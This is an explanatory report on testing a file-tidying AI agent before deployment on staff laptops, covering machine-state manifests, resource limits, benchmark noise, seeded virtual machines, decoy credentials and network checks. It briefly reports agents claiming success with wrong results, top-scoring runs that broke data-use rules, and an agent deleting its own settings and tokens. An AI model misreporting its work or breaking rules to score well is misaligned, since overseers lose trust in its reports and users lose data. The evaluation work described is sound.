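Windows stores saved passwords in Credential Manager, and macOS stores them in the Keychain. Both can list their entries without showing the passwords, but the list is private too, since it may include a health portal or a job site. The script should sort the entries into fixed groups, such as mail, file storage and payroll, and report only which groups are present. For each group of work systems, the tester records whether the login lets the agent read, change, send or pay.

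### Programs, tools and settings

An agent in a container usually has the machine to itself, but on a laptop the employee may keep working while the agent runs. Zhou and colleagues describe windows that open, close and move while the agent is still reasoning, so its click may land on something it didn't intend. In one of their examples, an agent that wants to inspect a product page in a background tab takes a screenshot of the whole desktop, which may show an unrelated login page instead.

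Files can change in the same way. Suppose the tidying agent finds at 10:00 that two reports are identical, the employee corrects one at 10:10, and the agent deletes that one at 10:20. Either report was safe to delete when the agent compared them, but the deletion now loses the correction. *EnvOS* (2026) tests this problem with an insurance claim in which the policy limit changes after the agent has read it. It also warns that such a test can go wrong without anyone noticing, for instance if the limit changes before the agent has seen the first value. A tester who edits one of the reports during a run needs a log showing that the agent compared them before the edit.

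Background services and scheduled jobs can also interfere with an agent's work. A backup program may lock files at noon, and a clean-up job may empty the Downloads folder every month. The script can list program names and job times. It should leave out window titles, which contain document names, and the full command that started each program, which sometimes contains passwords.

Tools with the same name can behave differently on different systems. macOS includes the BSD versions of many commands, while most Linux containers use the GNU versions. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took commands that models had written on a Mac and ran them unchanged in a Linux container. In one set of 56 tasks, commands from Qwen3.5-27B, run without its reasoning mode, passed 44 tasks on the Mac and 49 on Linux, while commands from Claude Fable 5 passed 54 on the Mac and 51 on Linux. These differences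 are small, but they show that a tester cannot apply one correction to every model. In a larger set of runs, between 23 and 47 per cent of the failed commands still returned the code for success, so a test on either system should inspect the files.

Containers made for testing may also lack tools that a person would have. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on code for business-management software, normally shows them the code only as plain text, because the usual development tools are not readily available to agents on machines without a display. Software versions also change. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, found 28 tasks that needed repair. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 43 per cent of these needed it because packages, online interfaces or web pages had changed since the release.

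The manifest should give the version of each tool the agent can call and the date of the run. Shell settings also matter, because they can make the delete command ask for confirmation or replace it with another program. Their variables often hold passwords or tokens, so the script can record the names of the commands that the settings redefine and skip all values.

### Network, volume of data, clock and language

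A container normally has a private network with internet access, or no network. A staff laptop may connect through a VPN to the firm's internal servers, and a shared drive looks much like a local folder. Deleting a file from a shared drive can remove it for a whole department, often without sending it to the laptop's recycle bin. The script should count the shared drives, record which ones the user can change, and replace server names with labels such as "drive A".

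Years of use also leave a laptop with far more data than any test needs. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, criticise other benchmarks for using empty desktops. Their own gives an invented office manager 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 10,746 visits to web pages. They chose these figures rather than measuring what people have, so a firm still has to count what is on its own machines. A large volume of data can push an instruction out of the agent's context, as may have happened to Yue, and make the right file harder to identify. An agent that finds only "budget.xlsx" in the container may have to choose between "budget_final.xlsx", "budget_final2.xlsx" and a copy from 2019 on the laptop.

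The script can record the number of files, their total size, the oldest file's date and the number of names that occur more than once. It should also record the length of the longest path, because many Windows programs still have trouble with paths longer than about 260 characters, and sorting files into subfolders by project makes paths longer.

Containers commonly use universal time and English settings. If the firm is in New York and the agent sorts files by month, a file an employee saved at 9 p.m. on 31 March would go under April in the container but March on the laptop. A date such as 03/04/2026 can mean 4 March or 3 April, depending on the region. These mistakes are easy to overlook because they don't cause errors. The script can copy the time zone, language, date format and decimal sign unchanged, since they reveal little about a person.

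### The agent's own memory, and devices

An agent in a container starts with no history. On a laptop, it may have saved notes about the user, instructions from earlier jobs, added tools, and a list of commands that it may run without asking. A permission that an employee gave in a hurry in May can remove an approval prompt that the firm relies on in September. The same version of the agent may therefore behave differently on two laptops. An agent can also destroy its own settings. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent installing a new connection damaged its settings file and then deleted it, along with all saved connections and tokens.

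The manifest should list the model and harness versions, the standing permissions, and checksums of any instruction files the firm issued. Saved notes may contain anything the employee has told the agent, so the script only counts them, and the employee decides whether the tester may read them.

Devices and firmware have no real counterpart in a container. A laptop, for example, can go to sleep in the middle of a copy. At this point it is enough to list the laptop's model, its firmware version and the types of device attached, without serial numbers.

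### A manifest for the firm's laptops

Microsoft recommends that every test result come with an environment manifest listing the operating system, tool versions, model, harness, and settings of the language server, a program that checks code while someone writes it. That list suits programming agents, but the manifest for the tidying agent also needs to include the state that affects files.

Nobody could list every detail of a machine's state. Huang and colleagues counted more than 100,000 files within reach on an ordinary computer, but people and agents doing typical desktop tasks used only a tiny fraction of them. This makes a one-page manifest practical, but a faulty command could still reach the other files. So the firm should rank differences by the harm they could allow as well as by how often the agent is likely to encounter them.

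A rough scale is enough to rank the differences. For likelihood, 3 means that the agent will meet the difference on most laptops, 2 on some, and 1 on few or only if something unusual happens. For harm, 3 means a loss that may be permanent or that affects other people, 2 a loss that takes hours to repair, and 1 a failed or untidy job. The tester multiplies the two scores and breaks ties by the greater harm, then by the number of laptops affected. The firm and the figures below, which are for a sample of 24 Windows laptops and 6 Macs, are invented.

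| Rank | State | Staff laptops (30) | Container | Changes | Likelihood × harm | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents synchronised online | 30 | None | Choice, effect, recovery | 3 × 3 = 9 | Reproduced, with an invented account |
| 2 | More than 10,000 files | 28 | 500 files | Choice | 3 × 3 = 9 | Varied: 500, 5,000 and 50,000 |
| 3 | Shared drive that the user can change | 26 | None | Effect, recovery | 2 × 3 = 6 | Untested: the agent's account gets no access |
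| 4 | Workbooks that draw on other files | 14 | None | Choice, effect | 2 × 3 = 6 | Reproduced |
| 5 | Junctions or redirected folders | 4 | None | Effect | 2 × 3 = 6 | Varied: with and without |
| 6 | Documents open in other programs | 30 | None | Choice, effect | 3 × 2 = 6 | Reproduced |
| 7 | Less than 10 GB free | 5 | 200 GB free | Effect | 2 × 2 = 4 | Varied: ample and nearly full |
| 8 | Saved logins for mail and payroll | 30 | None | Effect, recovery | 1 × 3 = 3 | Untested: the agent has no browser or network access |
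| 9 | Local time and date format | 30 | Universal time, US English | Choice | 3 × 1 = 3 | Reproduced |
| 10 | Consent prompts for Documents | 6 | None | Choice, effect | 2 × 1 = 2 | Untested: a technician answers them at installation |

The firm might at first give the shared drive a likelihood of 1, because the job concerns only Documents and Downloads. But 42 per cent of the cases that Zhong and colleagues examined involved harm outside the project folder, so the firm has reason to score it higher. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent left damage that the user could not fully repair, which supports giving recovery a lot of weight. These percentages cannot serve as probabilities, because they come from public reports, mostly about programming agents, and share the reporting bias of the incidents described earlier.

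The reasons in the last column hold only if the laptops stay as described. If the firm later gives the agent a browser, the saved logins become usable and the eighth row needs a new score. The scores are judgements, and two testers could easily disagree about a 2 or a 3. If they do, they should check whether the disagreement changes the marks. For example, it makes no difference whether open documents rank third or sixth if the firm intends to reproduce them anyway.

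A table of totals also doesn't show which features occur together. Five laptops are short of space and four have redirected folders, but some of these may be the same machines. A laptop with a small main drive may well have both, with the redirected files outside the backup. The firm should keep the 30 separate outputs and look at the laptops with several high-ranking features, because one of them may be a better model for the test machine than an average of all 30.

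Running the script before and after each trial can also reveal changes that the task's own test script does not check, such as a new scheduled job or fewer files outside Documents. The firm should rerun it on the laptops every few months and after large updates. If synchronisation has changed or the agent has a new harness, the comparison shows which earlier trials need repeating.

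## Running the container stage: resources, tools and what a score means

The purpose of the container stage is to find, cheaply and over hundreds of runs, faults that would appear on any computer, such as a script that removes both copies of a duplicate. The resulting score depends partly on the agent and partly on settings that testers often leave at their defaults, including the memory limit, the time limit and the name of the agent's working folder. The tester should fix these settings before the first run and report them with the score.

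### Many runs on many sets of files

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They ran six agents ten times each, at two settings of the model's randomness, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software. Each agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Scores still varied with the randomness set to zero.

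The firm's result of 98 passes in 100 runs is consistent with a true success rate from about 93 to 99 per cent, which would mean between 3 and 21 botched laptops out of 300. Comparing two versions of the agent takes more runs. If one version succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, the tester needs about 135 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates are 98 and 96 per cent, the tester needs about 1,100 runs of each.

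*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a similar problem on a task with a finer scale than pass or fail. Agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and each of six combinations of harness and model made 52 attempts under fixed settings. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. A tester who keeps the best-scoring version may therefore keep one that breaks the rules. The test script for the tidying agent should check the final folders and also check the log for forbidden actions.

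An agent's failures often cluster on a few tasks, so the choice of files matters as well as the number of runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, repeated one configuration five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. One of the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt and 15.5 per cent on all of five attempts. If every task had had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been about 0.5 per cent, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

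The firm should therefore make, say, 20 different sets of files and run the agent five times on each. It may again get 98 passes out of 100, but both failures may be on the same set, which contains hundreds of scanned receipts with names like "scan0001". Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate on that set, so the firm would run it another hundred times. If the agent keeps failing, an employee with a similar folder faces a risk of failure much higher than 2 per cent.

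Developers should not see all 20 sets. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the improved programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement remained. An agent may also do worse on new files if its developers have adjusted its instructions until it passes on the files they have. Testing it on a few sets the developers have never used would show this.

### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

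When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, its scores did not match those on the public leaderboard. As many as 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of container errors, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) explains the cause and reports an experiment on it.

Software that runs containers has two memory settings, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves for a container in advance and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one memory figure for each task. Anthropic's system used that figure for both settings, so it immediately killed any container that briefly needed slightly more memory. The service behind the public leaderboard let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

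Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no cap. The table shows the three settings that Anthropic reports in the most detail. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
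|---|---|---|
| Recommended figure as both guarantee and hard limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended figure | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended figure prevented crashes but hardly raised the score. Anthropic believes, based on its data, that most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. With no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, about 2 points of that rise would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes them to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test programs that use a lot of memory.

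One of the tasks, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which model appears better at the task.

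A single figure for memory works badly because agents use memory in short bursts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of programming tasks in containers without resource limits. The harness used about 185 MB throughout, while commands such as software tests caused bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A limit near the average would have killed that container, and reserving enough for the peak would have left over 90 per cent of the memory unused. Agents also tend to repeat failing tests without freeing the memory from earlier attempts, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may kill the container on a later one.

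The size of the effect depends on the tasks. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with 10 samples each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic had expected a smaller effect because these problems need fewer resources. Its other models showed the same trend on Terminal-Bench to differing degrees, but it had not rigorously tested models from other companies.

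Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of resources and a hard limit for each task. The two should be far enough apart to absorb short bursts of use, but close enough that scores at either end differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended figure met this condition. However, a p-value of 0.40 does not show that the limits had no effect, and scores within this range still differed by almost 2 points. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

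Gaps of about that size separate some of the leading models. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, a company that makes data for testing AI, gives Claude Opus 5.5 64.8 per cent, plus or minus 3.1, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 61.8, plus or minus 2.9. That difference would be a weak reason for the firm to choose one over the other. Published scores can also come from a different harness than the one the firm uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, lists only the result from the best harness for each model version on its leaderboard.

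### How Terminal-Bench reset its limits

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench had already reported in May 2026 that eight tasks in version 2.0 lacked the resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Time limits also lowered scores. *Benchmarks as Software* found that replacing the Codex harness with Terminus-2, Harbor's reference harness, cut an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points on version 2.1. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from the model running out of time with Terminus-2.

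In August, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of headroom and then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. According to Terminal-Bench, every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The change supports Anthropic's view that the old limits distorted some scores, but does not independently confirm it, because Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, also ran the calibration.

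Terminal-Bench also has a version numbering system that a firm could copy for its own tests. A change to the first number means users must rerun the agents, for example because the tasks or resource limits have changed. A change to the second means only the test scripts have changed, so users can rescore the stored results. A change to the third leaves old scores valid.

Harbor can apply a new test script to the stored output of a finished trial without running the agent again, which is much cheaper than repeating the trial. This works only if the tester saved the files the new script needs. For example, the firm can check later whether the agent emptied any files outside Documents only if each trial saved a copy of the folders that contained them.

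### Recording limits and interrupted runs

A report may give a memory figure that the software did not enforce. Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists options to treat the figure as a reservation, a hard limit, both or neither, or to leave the choice to the service that runs the containers. If a task gives no figure, the service's default applies. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, recorded a limit of 8 GB for each container but did not enforce it, and memory use sometimes went higher. Its prompt also told the agent that it had four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Anyone who changes the actual allocation has to update the prompt too, or the agent will plan for the wrong resources.

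Testers need a rule, written in advance, for runs that end early, or they may be tempted to blame awkward failures on the equipment. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, excludes runs interrupted by failures of outside services but scores runs in which the agent itself used up the memory. This rule is sensible for scoring the tidying agent too. But if the connection to the model fails while the agent is moving files, the tester should still check for lost or half-copied files after excluding the run, because the same failure can happen on an employee's laptop.

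The test script needs to be checked before any agent runs. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an article by one of the benchmark's reviewers, a correct reference solution must receive full marks and doing nothing must receive zero. The firm therefore needs to run the script on a folder that a person has tidied and on an untouched one.

The record should also include network access. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes settings for open access, access only to listed addresses, and no access. The agent and the test script can have different settings. The tidying agent needs to reach only its model, so the tester should block every other address and log any attempt to reach one.

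### Operating system, folder names and language servers

In July 2026, Microsoft reported that the operating system also influenced the programming agents it tested. It gave four models the same requests on Windows and Linux, and several chose .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The agents also typed their commands in PowerShell on Windows and usually in bash on Linux. Microsoft finds that models write bash more fluently and recover from errors in it more reliably, and attributes this to the much larger amount of bash in their training data. The firm's score of 98 per cent comes from a Linux container, but most of its laptops run Windows, so the score may overstate how well the agent would work on them.

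User and folder names can also affect what an agent does. Microsoft tested which cloud service an agent would choose if nobody specified one, but it ran the test under a user named "azureuser", so the name of Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, appeared in every file path the agent saw. The agent chose Azure, and Microsoft could not tell whether it would have done so anyway. In folders with names such as "poc", short for proof of concept, agents left out login checks and simplified error handling.

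Microsoft also saw agents correct mistakes in their code as soon as a language server reported them. A bare container often has no language server, so the agent doesn't find the same mistakes until it tries to build the program, and fixing them then takes extra steps. A container without one is therefore unrealistic as a programmer's computer, though it does resemble most of the firm's laptops, because office staff rarely have such tools.

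These observations are plausible, but Microsoft gives no sample sizes, and identical runs differ enough that some of the effects may be chance. The firm can test the effect of folder names with a few hundred runs, half in a folder called "poc" and half in one called "project", with everything else the same. It should count how often the agent passes and how often it compares two files before deleting one.

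### Comparable conditions and realistic ones

Microsoft advises testers to fix the environment and give it neutral names, but also to match it to the people who will use the agent. An environment can be fixed without being neutral. A Windows container with an invented user called Maria Lopez and a folder called "Clients 2023" is as repeatable as a Linux container with a folder called "project", as long as the tester uses the same values in every run and records them in the manifest.

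A neutral environment is useful for comparing results over time or between organisations. The firm can run the same reference test after every change to the agent, and a lower score will suggest that the change broke something. Public leaderboards also need identical conditions. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) says that a leaderboard is useful only if it evaluates every entry equally. The benchmark's maintainers asked the developers of one agent to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits.

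A matched environment is better for decisions about users, including the choice between agents, whose ranking can change with the conditions. In the bn-fit-modify task, a model that installs large packages might do better than other models on a big server but worse on a machine with little free memory. The time limit should also suit the purpose. Eight hours is reasonable for finding out what a model can do at all, but the firm may want the tidying finished within a lunch break.

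The firm should keep both tests. The matched one will change whenever the laptops do, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, while the reference test can stay the same for longer. The settings might look like this, with invented figures:

| Setting | Reference test | Matched test |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | Checking each change to the agent | Deciding whether the agent suits the laptops |
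| Operating system | Linux | Windows |
| User and folder | "user" and "project" | Invented names of the kinds found on laptops, some with spaces and accents |
| Files | The original 500 | 20 sets of 500 to 50,000 files |
| Memory | 4 GB guaranteed, killed at 12 GB | 2 GB guaranteed, killed at 6 GB, the amount usually free on the smallest laptop |
| Time limit | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Clock and dates | Universal time, US English | New York time, with the laptops' date formats |
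| Network | The model's address only | The model's address only |
| Runs | 135 after each change | 20 on each set |

Harbor uses Linux containers by default but can also run Windows ones, so the firm can test PowerShell commands and Windows file names without a full virtual machine. The firm has to test the Macs at a later stage.

If the agent passes 98 per cent of the reference runs but only 85 per cent of the matched ones, the firm should use the lower figure to decide about the laptops. The tester can then look for the cause by changing one setting at a time, starting with the operating system and the number of files.

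### What a pass means for the tidying agent

Suppose the agent passes 392 of the 400 matched runs and never loses a file it should have kept. The firm can then say that this model, with this harness and these limits, sorts invented folders of up to 50,000 files correctly about 98 per cent of the time. The agent could still lose files in use, because even with no losses in 400 independent runs, the true loss rate could be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or two or three of the 300 laptops. Even that limit holds only if the employees' folders resemble the invented ones.

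The result also does not cover machine state that the container lacked. Of the ten differences in the firm's table of machine state, an ordinary container can reproduce four: the large number of files, the workbooks that draw on other files, the nearly full disk and the local date format. A Windows container can probably hold junctions as well. The agent has not yet been tested with a document that someone is editing, a consent prompt or a shared drive. The firm also does not know whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, or how it copes with the timing of real disks and devices. The highest-ranked difference, documents synchronised online, is also untested because it needs a machine that runs the synchronisation program and has an account that the agent can safely damage.

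## Building a disposable virtual machine that resembles a used computer

A virtual machine running the laptops' operating system can reproduce most of the differences on the firm's list that a container cannot, including the synchronised Documents folder. But a new installation of Windows is about as empty as a container, so the tester has to make it resemble a used computer.

The tester first chooses the operating system that the users run, then installs their software, adds invented files and accounts, and takes a snapshot. For each trial, the tester runs the agent, compares the machine's state before and after the run, and resets the machine to the snapshot.

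### The operating system and its programs

Most of the firm's laptops run Windows, so the first virtual machine should run the Windows version listed in the manifest. The easiest way to get the right settings is to follow the firm's procedure for setting up new laptops. This installs the office programs, the synchronisation program and the virus scanner, which may slow or block a script that deletes hundreds of files. It may also add certificates and VPN settings that give access to the firm's internal network, and the tester must remove those. Automatic updates should stay off until the last trial is finished, because an update partway through would make early and late trials run on different systems.

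The tester should install the agent in the form that employees will receive. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 macOS tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2 per cent of them on a single attempt when it had only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It completed 73.7 per cent inside OpenClaw, which also gave it commands and a library of prepared instructions for common jobs.

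If an agent works through the screen, the tester also has to check that the virtual machine passes on its clicks and keystrokes correctly. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a program that records the input it receives and compares it with the intended input, which exposed several errors in widely used tools. The virtual machine should also respond with about the same delay as a laptop. Test systems usually take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to a few milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra slowed from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds per task. Some screenshots now arrived before a dialog box had opened, so the agent had to look again.

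### One invented person, 17 applications

Seeding is difficult mainly because the data has to be consistent. If the calendar shows a trip to Philadelphia but the mailbox has no booking and the bank account shows no charge, an agent that checks all three may get stuck on an inconsistency the tester created by accident.

Jang and colleagues avoided this in MyPCBench by describing one person in a structured file and having a program generate everything else from it. The person is Michael Scott, the branch manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*. The file has 16 sections, including his contacts, finances, routines and trips. The program uses it to fill 17 web applications that imitate real services, including a bank, a mail service, an airline and a food-delivery company. The applications hold about 42,000 records in total, and he is already logged in to all of them.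 The program also writes his browser history and puts meeting notes, expense reports and boarding passes in his home folder.

The records agree because the file lists events, and each event produces records in several places. For example, a dinner at a seafood restaurant on 28 March 2026 produces a table reservation, a bank charge, a calendar entry, web searches about romantic restaurants, and a message asking a colleague what to wear. The applications also stay consistent while the agent works. If the agent orders food, a charge appears at the bank and a confirmation appears in the mailbox. The file also includes some deliberate contradictions to catch agents that read only one source.

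The program produces byte-for-byte identical data on any computer when given the same file and reference date. Jang and colleagues took a snapshot after the machine's first boot, and their test runner restores it before each of the 184 tasks.

The firm can create a fictional employee in the same way, such as Maria Lopez from the sales department. One event in her file might be a client meeting in March 2025. From that event, the program creates a calendar entry, an email with a price list attached, a copy of the price list in Downloads, a second copy in the client's project folder, and a budget workbook that draws its figures from the second copy. Many duplicates on real laptops arise in the same way. The program also records which copy the budget needs, so the test script can check that the agent kept it.

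The program should also set each file's date to match its event. Invented email addresses should end in example.com, a reserved domain, so that a stray message cannot reach a real person.

### Results on MyPCBench

Jang and colleagues started with 2,749 requests that people had made to OpenClaw, dropped those that were repetitive or impossible to stage, and rewrote the rest as tasks that fit Michael Scott. One task asks what he usually tips on food deliveries, and another asks whether he can afford trips to both Jamaica and Barbados. Each task has between 3 and 13 criteria. A separate language model uses the log and screenshots to judge whether the agent met each criterion, and the agent fully solves the task only if it meets them all.

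Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the six models, fully solving 55.4 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 39.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 29.3 per cent. Opus solved 66 per cent of the tasks that needed one application but only 36 per cent of those that spanned seven or more. The last group has just 22 tasks, of which Opus solved eight, and each model attempted each task only once. The two most common failures were stopping before the job was finished and never opening an application that the task required. The tidying agent could fail similarly by sorting Documents but not Downloads.

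Newer scores are higher but hard to compare. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official table from 15 July, puts Claude Opus 4.8 first with 62.0 per cent. That entry is self-reported, and the agent had up to 200 steps rather than 100. In the same table, Sonnet 4.6 scores 50.5 per cent, 11 points above the original figure, with an identical average number of steps. Yutori doesn't explain the increase. The identical step count suggests that somebody regraded the same runs under different rules, which would explain the whole increase.

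In September, Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 38 of the tasks and reported a score above 90 per cent, with credit for each criterion met. By the same measure, Opus 4.6 scored 81.8 per cent on all 184 tasks, and it fully solved 55.4 per cent of them. The best agents may soon score too close to the maximum for MyPCBench to distinguish between them, but its way of seeding a machine would still be just as useful to the firm.

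### How an invented user differs from a real one

A high score on MyPCBench is weak evidence that an agent would do well on a real person's computer. One program wrote Michael Scott's records, so they agree except where the designers chose to add a conflict, and the designers know the right answer to each one. A real employee may have two calendars, neither complete, and a folder called "old" whose purpose she has forgotten. Nobody could write a test script to check whether an agent did what she would want with that folder.

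The applications are also easier to use than real services. The agent's instructions name the user and list all 17 applications with their addresses, and logins never expire. Jang and colleagues found that the two Claude models sometimes skipped an application's pages and fetched its data with commands, in one case over 55 rounds. The copies run on the same machine and accept such commands, but a real bank would probably block them.

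Jang and colleagues point out that they also chose a fictional character with low-sensitivity data, so their results cannot show how an agent handles, say, a medical letter. They used one person and one Linux desktop, so the results may not carry over to other people or systems.

Copying a real employee's files would give more realistic data, but someone would have to remove everything private first. Fu and colleagues did this for the small part of their test data that came from their own emails and notes. They replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and file paths by hand, and rewrote any passage that could identify someone. That is feasible for a few dozen documents but not for 50,000 files. The firm can get much of the benefit by taking the file counts, folder depths and file sizes from its survey of the laptops and inventing the contents. It can then ask two or three sales employees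 to look through Maria Lopez's machine and point out what seems wrong.

### Decoy credentials and stand-ins for outside services

The passwords and keys on the test machine should all be decoys, invented credentials that look real but work only on systems the tester controls. The tester might put a list of passwords in Maria Lopez's Documents folder, save a login for a payroll site in her browser, and leave a key for a file server in her user folder. Every run should get different decoys, so that if one turns up somewhere unexpected, the tester can tell which run it came from.

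The tester can search the harness's log for the decoy passwords to find out whether they entered the model's input. If they did, employees with a similar list may end up sending their real passwords to the company that runs the model, even if the agent files the list in the right folder. An attempt to log in with a decoy is more serious, because sorting files never requires logging in.

To record such attempts, the tester needs stand-ins, programs inside the test network that answer in place of outside services. A stand-in mail server accepts and stores messages but does not deliver them. It should not refuse a message, because the tester could then not see what the agent would have done after sending it. MyPCBench's 17 applications are elaborate stand-ins, but testing the tidying agent requires only a few simple ones, such as a mail server, a file server and a payroll login page.

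Synchronisation is harder to imitate, because the tester wants to see how the real program handles deletions and conflicts between copies. The firm should therefore use the real service, with an invented account that shares no folder with any employee. The tester will have to let the test network reach that service's addresses, and should allow no others.

### Checking the network boundary

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations. Such errors can happen even at a company that runs these tests routinely, so a firm setting one up for the first time has to check its settings before the agent runs.

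The restrictions belong outside the virtual machine, in the host or in a separate gateway that all its traffic must pass through. An agent with administrator rights can change a firewall inside the machine, perhaps while trying to repair what looks like a broken connection. MyPCBench gives its agents the administrator password and leaves the machine's outgoing internet connection open. The machine's data are all invented, so there is little to leak, but an agent can still use the connection to affect other people's systems. Testers can also supply a real access key for a language model, which then writes replies from Michael Scott's contacts. The firm should keep that key outside the machine.

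Aggarwal and colleagues run the agent and the desktop in separate isolated environments, so the desktop needs no connection to the model. The firm cannot fully copy this arrangement if the harness will run on the laptops. Its virtual machine needs one connection to the model and another to the synchronisation service.

The check itself can be a short script that runs inside the virtual machine, once under Maria Lopez's account and once with administrator rights. It tries to reach:

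- a public website, by name and by numerical address
- the host and other computers on the firm's network
- the firm's real mail, file and payroll servers
- the model, the synchronisation service and the stand-ins

Only the attempts in the last group should succeed. The gateway's log should show every attempt that passed through it, which confirms that it would also record the agent's. The tester repeats the check after any change to the host, the gateway or the snapshot, and stops the trials if the log shows an unexpected connection.

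### Comparing the machine before and after

The comparison has to cover failed runs too, because they can leave a job half done. *LegacyWorld* gave agents 28 jobs in Windows programs, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records, and measured how often they left unwanted changes. Experts had confirmed that 18 of the jobs resembled real work. Each job had a written statement of the starting state, the goal, and the changes the agent was allowed or forbidden to make. The test runner then compared files and database records with this statement.

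The table gives results for four of the six models, as percentages of the 28 jobs.

| Model | Completed correctly | Not completed, nothing damaged | Reported success, but result or state wrong | Not completed, unwanted changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

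In one run, an agent added a new patient and reported success with a plausible summary, but the database contained the wrong insurance number. A clinic would have had to find and correct that record, whereas it could have just repeated the run if the agent had stopped without saving anything.

Across all six models, 24 of the 168 runs ended with a wrong result or an unwanted change. The agent reported success in 19 of them and failed to finish in the other five, so the tester has to inspect every run. Some of the 19 may have done no lasting harm, because this group in *LegacyWorld* also includes wrong answers to questions. Each model tried each job only once, so small differences between models mean little.

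GPT-5.4 damaged nothing but completed only one job, which shows why a tester should report damage and completion separately. The harness may partly explain this result, since it let agents stop safely when the screen looked wrong. In *MacAgentBench*, the same model completed 58.4 per cent of the tasks using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, though the tasks and the system were different. *OSWorld2.0*, the successor to OSWorld, also reports safety separately from task completion.

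Half-finished work is a particular risk for the tidying agent. Suppose the disk fills up while it is moving a project folder from Downloads to Documents. The agent stops and correctly reports that it has failed, but half the project is in each place. If the employee runs it again, it may mistake partly copied files for complete ones and delete the originals. After a failed run, the tester should therefore run the agent again on the same machine before resetting it.

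For the comparison, the tester lists every file with its size, date and checksum, along with the links, scheduled jobs and saved settings. The agent may move files within Documents and Downloads and delete the planted duplicates, but any other change needs an explanation. Windows also changes many files by itself as programs write logs and update caches. The tester can let the machine run for an hour without the agent to learn which changes are normal. The exceptions for these changes should be as narrow as possible, because ignoring whole folders could hide real damage.

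Before the machine shuts down, a script has to check that the documents that were open are still open and that the unsaved text is still there, because this evidence disappears at shutdown. The tester can compare the files afterwards by reading the virtual disk from the host, where the agent cannot have altered the tools. The online copy of the synchronised folder needs its own comparison, because a deletion may have reached the service even if the file still exists on the machine.

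### The cost of a reset

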